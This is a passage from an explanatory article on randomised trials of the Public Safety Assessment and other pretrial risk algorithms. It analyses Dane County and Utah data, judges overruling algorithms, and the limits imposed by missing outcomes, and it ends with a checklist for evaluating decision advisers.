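| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 |
| Given cash bail, but would have had no arrest if released (unneeded bail) | u₀ (unknown) | u₁ (unknown) |

The records show 20 fewer mistaken releases with the score. The change in unneeded bail takes one more step. Since chance formed the groups, both should contain about the same number of people who would have had no arrest if released. Some of them went free and the rest got cash bail, so

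600 + u₀ = 610 + u₁, which means u₁ = u₀ − 10.

The score therefore also prevented 10 cases of unneeded bail. In total it prevented 30 errors, or 3 in every 100 cases.

Judges' error rate was three percentage points lower with the score than without it, but the two rates themselves remain unknown. If everyone who got cash bail without the score would have stayed out of trouble, judges were wrong 40% of the time without the score and 37% with it. If none of them would have, the rates are 16% and 13%.

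The two errors may not be equally serious. If unneeded bail is ℓ times as bad as a mistaken release, then

change in total loss = change in mistaken releases − ℓ × change in releases without an arrest.

With ℓ = 1, this gives −20 − 10 = −30, as before.

The third condition is the hardest to guarantee. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests, so that no defendant appeared twice. But the same judges decided cases both with and without the score, and a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may learn to guess them. The trial would then understate how much the PSA changes the decisions of a judge who has never used it.

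### The Dane County results

The Dane County analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Release | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| **Agreement** | | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

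Judges agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points when they saw it, and only this rise reflects its influence. With the score, judges set cash bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail was 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it. A court that tracked only this rate would have concluded that judges ignored the score.

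The score did not significantly change judges' accuracy, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests. It also did not significantly change their accuracy for male, female, white or non-white defendants.

The score may still have affected accuracy. If it moved decisions only towards its own recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of them, so accuracy could have risen or fallen by at most about 5.6 percentage points. A simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about seven points for new arrests, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm, although Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise.

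Dane County stopped randomising before it had the trial's final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the court would receive the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final results four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

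### Putting limits on the algorithm alone

The PSA did not make the decisions in any group of the trial, so the trial cannot give an exact comparison between the PSA and a judge. But the researchers know what the PSA recommended in every case, which is enough to set limits on the difference between the two.

Judges did not see the PSA score in 943 cases. In 659 of these, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, so both were right or both were wrong, and these cases do not affect the comparison between them. In 195, the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the defendant's later behaviour shows which was right. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and nobody knows what would have happened if the defendant had been released.

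Suppose that 50 of the 195 later had a new arrest. The PSA was right about those 50 and the judge about the other 145, so the PSA made 95 more errors than the judge. With the 89 unknown cases included, the difference is 6 errors if the PSA was right about all of them and 184 if it was wrong about all of them. Its error rate is therefore between 0.6 and 19.5 percentage points higher than the judge's.

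The answer is clearer for rare outcomes. If only 10 of the 195 had a violent arrest, the PSA would be 175 behind, and it would still be 86 behind even if it were right in all 89 unknown cases.

Cases from the other half of the trial, in which judges saw the score, narrow the range. These judges less often set cash bail for people the score recommended releasing, so the records cover the behaviour of more of those people.

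Following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unneeded bail than judges imposed, particularly for non-white defendants, without clearly reducing mistaken releases. When the outcome measured was violent arrest, the PSA's total error rate was significantly higher than the judges'. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the PSA because its recommendations are also meant to prevent missed court dates and non-violent crime, and bail set for those reasons usually counts as an error when only violent arrests are considered.

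The comparison also depends on how bad unneeded bail is relative to a mistaken release. For violent arrests, the data favour the judge if unneeded bail is at least 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Below those values, the data do not show whether the judge or the PSA alone is better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the data did not favour the PSA alone at any of them.

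The same method can assess an algorithm that nobody used in the trial, as long as researchers can compute its choice in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide each case from the PSA's inputs. Llama 3 would also have imposed more unneeded bail than the judges did. This result is weak evidence about current models, but researchers could repeat the test with a new model on the same records.

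### When to show the score and when to follow it

A trial can also show which kinds of cases benefit from advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive two rules. Under the first, judges see the score only in the kinds of cases where showing it reduced errors. Unlike the triage rule described earlier, this rule does not assume that judges follow all advice, because the trial measured how they used it.

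Under the second rule, a judge should adopt the recommendation only where doing so would reduce errors even under the worst assumption about the unobserved outcomes. Where the evidence is unclear, the judge decides.

The researchers kept both rules simple by allowing them to change in only one direction as the risk scores rose. When the outcome was new arrests, both rules would give the judge the PSA only for defendants who had the violence flag and relatively high scores on the other two risks.

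The estimated gains were small. Showing the score selectively reduced the error rate by about one percentage point, and the rule for following it reduced the worst-case rate by 0.4 points. A court should test either rule on new cases before adopting it, partly because judges could infer something about the defendant from a missing score if scores were shown selectively.

### The same score with stricter judges

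In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from a trial in four Utah counties. When judges didn't see the PSA score, they released 18.3% of defendants, although the PSA recommended releasing 66%. When they saw it, they released 23.6%. The PSA was therefore more lenient than judges in Utah but harsher than judges in Dane County. Local formulas and judges differ, so a court can't assume that the PSA will have the same effect there as elsewhere.

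Utah judges made these decisions from documents, without a hearing. They saw the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, any criminal history they looked up and, in half the cases, the PSA. The researchers obtained the same material, which matters because simple comparisons of outcomes can mislead. Among defendants whose judges did not see the PSA, but for whom it recommended release, 9.8% of those released had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. Cash bail might have made new arrests more likely, or judges might have recognised which defendants were riskier and given them cash bail.

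### Why high risk does not show that intervening helps

A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases a defendant, but not what will happen if the judge sets cash bail. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four groups according to what would happen under each decision.

| Group | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
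| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A defendant might belong to the backlash group if, for example, he lost his job because he was jailed and then turned to theft. A risk score combines the preventable and hopeless groups, although cash bail prevents an arrest only in the first. The invented figures below describe 100 defendants of each of three kinds.

| Kind | Safe | Backlash | Preventable | Hopeless | Arrests if released | Arrests with cash bail |
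|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 2 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 7 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 75 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Groups A and B have the same risk, but cash bail prevents 33 arrests in A and causes five in B. Group C has a lower risk than B but benefits much more from cash bail.

A triage score, which is unrelated to the triage rule, estimates how likely a defendant is to belong to each group. The judge or court then assigns a loss to each decision within each group. The next table shows how the better choice depends on those losses. A new arrest after release counts as a loss of 1. "Regret" adds 0.5 for each person who would have had no arrest under the decision that the judge did not take.

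| What counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail costs 0.1, and arrests after bail are ignored | Cash bail | Cash bail | Cash bail |
| Bail costs 0.1, and arrests after bail cost 1 | Cash bail | Release | Cash bail |
| Bail costs 0.25, and arrests after bail cost 1 | Cash bail | Release | Release |
| As in the second row, plus regret after cash bail | Release | Release | Release |
| As in the second row, plus regret after either decision | Cash bail | Release | Cash bail |

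In the first row, a risk score is used as if it were a recommendation. B gets cash bail because what happens after the decision is not taken into account.

Nobody can tell which group a particular defendant belongs to, since each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the losses for each decision's outcome separately. The total then depends only on the last two columns of the table of defendants, which researchers can estimate without knowing how the groups overlap. With this method, the court can't assign an extra loss to a particular combination of outcomes, such as when a judge releases someone whose crime bail would have prevented.

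When judges have only two options, regret is also just another way of setting ordinary losses. It adds something new when they have more, such as low bail, high bail and detention.

Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on these values. The more harmful cash bail is taken to be, the better decisions made with the PSA look, because judges who saw it released more people. Giving regret a small weight favours the PSA in a wider range of settings, but a larger weight adds little, because regret also counts against releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For many values, the data do not show whether decisions were better with or without the PSA. Under some of them, the best simple rule the researchers could find would use cash bail far less than judges do now.

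If the choice is between release and cash bail, the trial's randomisation is enough to compare judges with and without the score. Evaluating a new rule also requires the assumption behind the heart-failure recommender described earlier, that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome. This is plausible in Utah because there is no hearing, but the researchers also had to assume that a language model's representation of the police accounts captured what mattered. They propose a way to evaluate decisions, but have not yet built a triage score for courts to use.

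### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In the trials, some judges decided without the score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where judges always had a score, from a risk tool the city had built itself. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

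A judge may overrule an algorithm because she is more lenient or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they worked out what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Selective labels are a problem here too, because judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody could observe how those people would have behaved. Cases reached judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. When a judge released almost everyone below a given score, the researchers could see how nearly all of those people behaved. They extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below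 that score were released. Without random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although the standard error on that figure is 14 percentage points. The estimates are too noisy to measure individual judges' performance reliably.

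The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants, but they seem to have made better use of information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

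Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. The better judges showed no such drop.

### How both findings can hold

In Dane County the algorithm alone tended to do worse than judges, while in the city a different algorithm did better than nine judges in ten. The judges, places and methods of comparison also differed.

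The Dane County analysis tests the PSA's recommendations as they are. The PSA recommends cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas judges set it in 25%. The city study ignores the algorithm's cut-off and tests only whether it ranks people by risk better than the judge. An algorithm can fail the first test and pass the second, as in this invented example with 100 defendants, 20 of whom would commit misconduct if released.

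| Who decides | Given cash bail | Mistaken releases | Unneeded bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Algorithm at its own cut-off | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| Algorithm at the judge's rate | 25 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

This algorithm ranks defendants slightly better than the judge does, but its cut-off for recommending release is too strict. A court could fix that by changing the cut-off. The example shows that the two findings can both be true, but not that this is what happened in Dane County.

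The main Dane County result was that showing judges the score made no clear difference. The city study can't test whether seeing the score helped judges, because every judge in it had the score. Judges can see advice from a better forecaster and still overrule it in the wrong cases. An average can also combine a few judges who use advice well with many who do not. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit every court.

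Other research is consistent with both results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%. They also cite a review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

### A checklist for any trial of an adviser

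MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county had introduced other policy changes together with the assessment, so the result applies to all the changes combined, not to the advice alone.

The form of the advice also matters. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges got explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, apart from any effect of the prediction itself, possibly because of the fear of blame described earlier. A trial that gives judges only a score therefore cannot show what will happen if a court adds a recommendation.

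| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did chance decide who got the advice, and did anything else change with it? | Training, new policies or a different display could explain the result |
| Could the advice affect the outcome other than through the decision? | If so, the trial cannot isolate the value of better decisions |
| Had the comparison group used the tool before? | People may remember or imitate its advice, which hides its effect |
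| How many decisions did the advice change? | If it changed 5% of them, accuracy cannot change by more than five points |
| How large an effect could the trial have missed? | "No significant difference" may mean that the trial was too small |
| Which outcomes are missing, and what fills the gap? | Randomisation may reveal a difference between two error rates but neither rate itself |
| Did the researchers compare the algorithm at its own cut-off or at the person's rate? | The first comparison also tests the cut-off, while the second tests only the ranking |
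| What happens to people after the intervention? | A high risk without it does not show that it helps |
| Does the conclusion survive other reasonable costs for each error? | A court and a defendant may value the same errors differently |
| Do some people use the advice much better than others? | An average of zero can combine gains and losses |
| Did the trial test the rule that the organisation will adopt? | People may respond differently to silence, or to a score, under a new rule |
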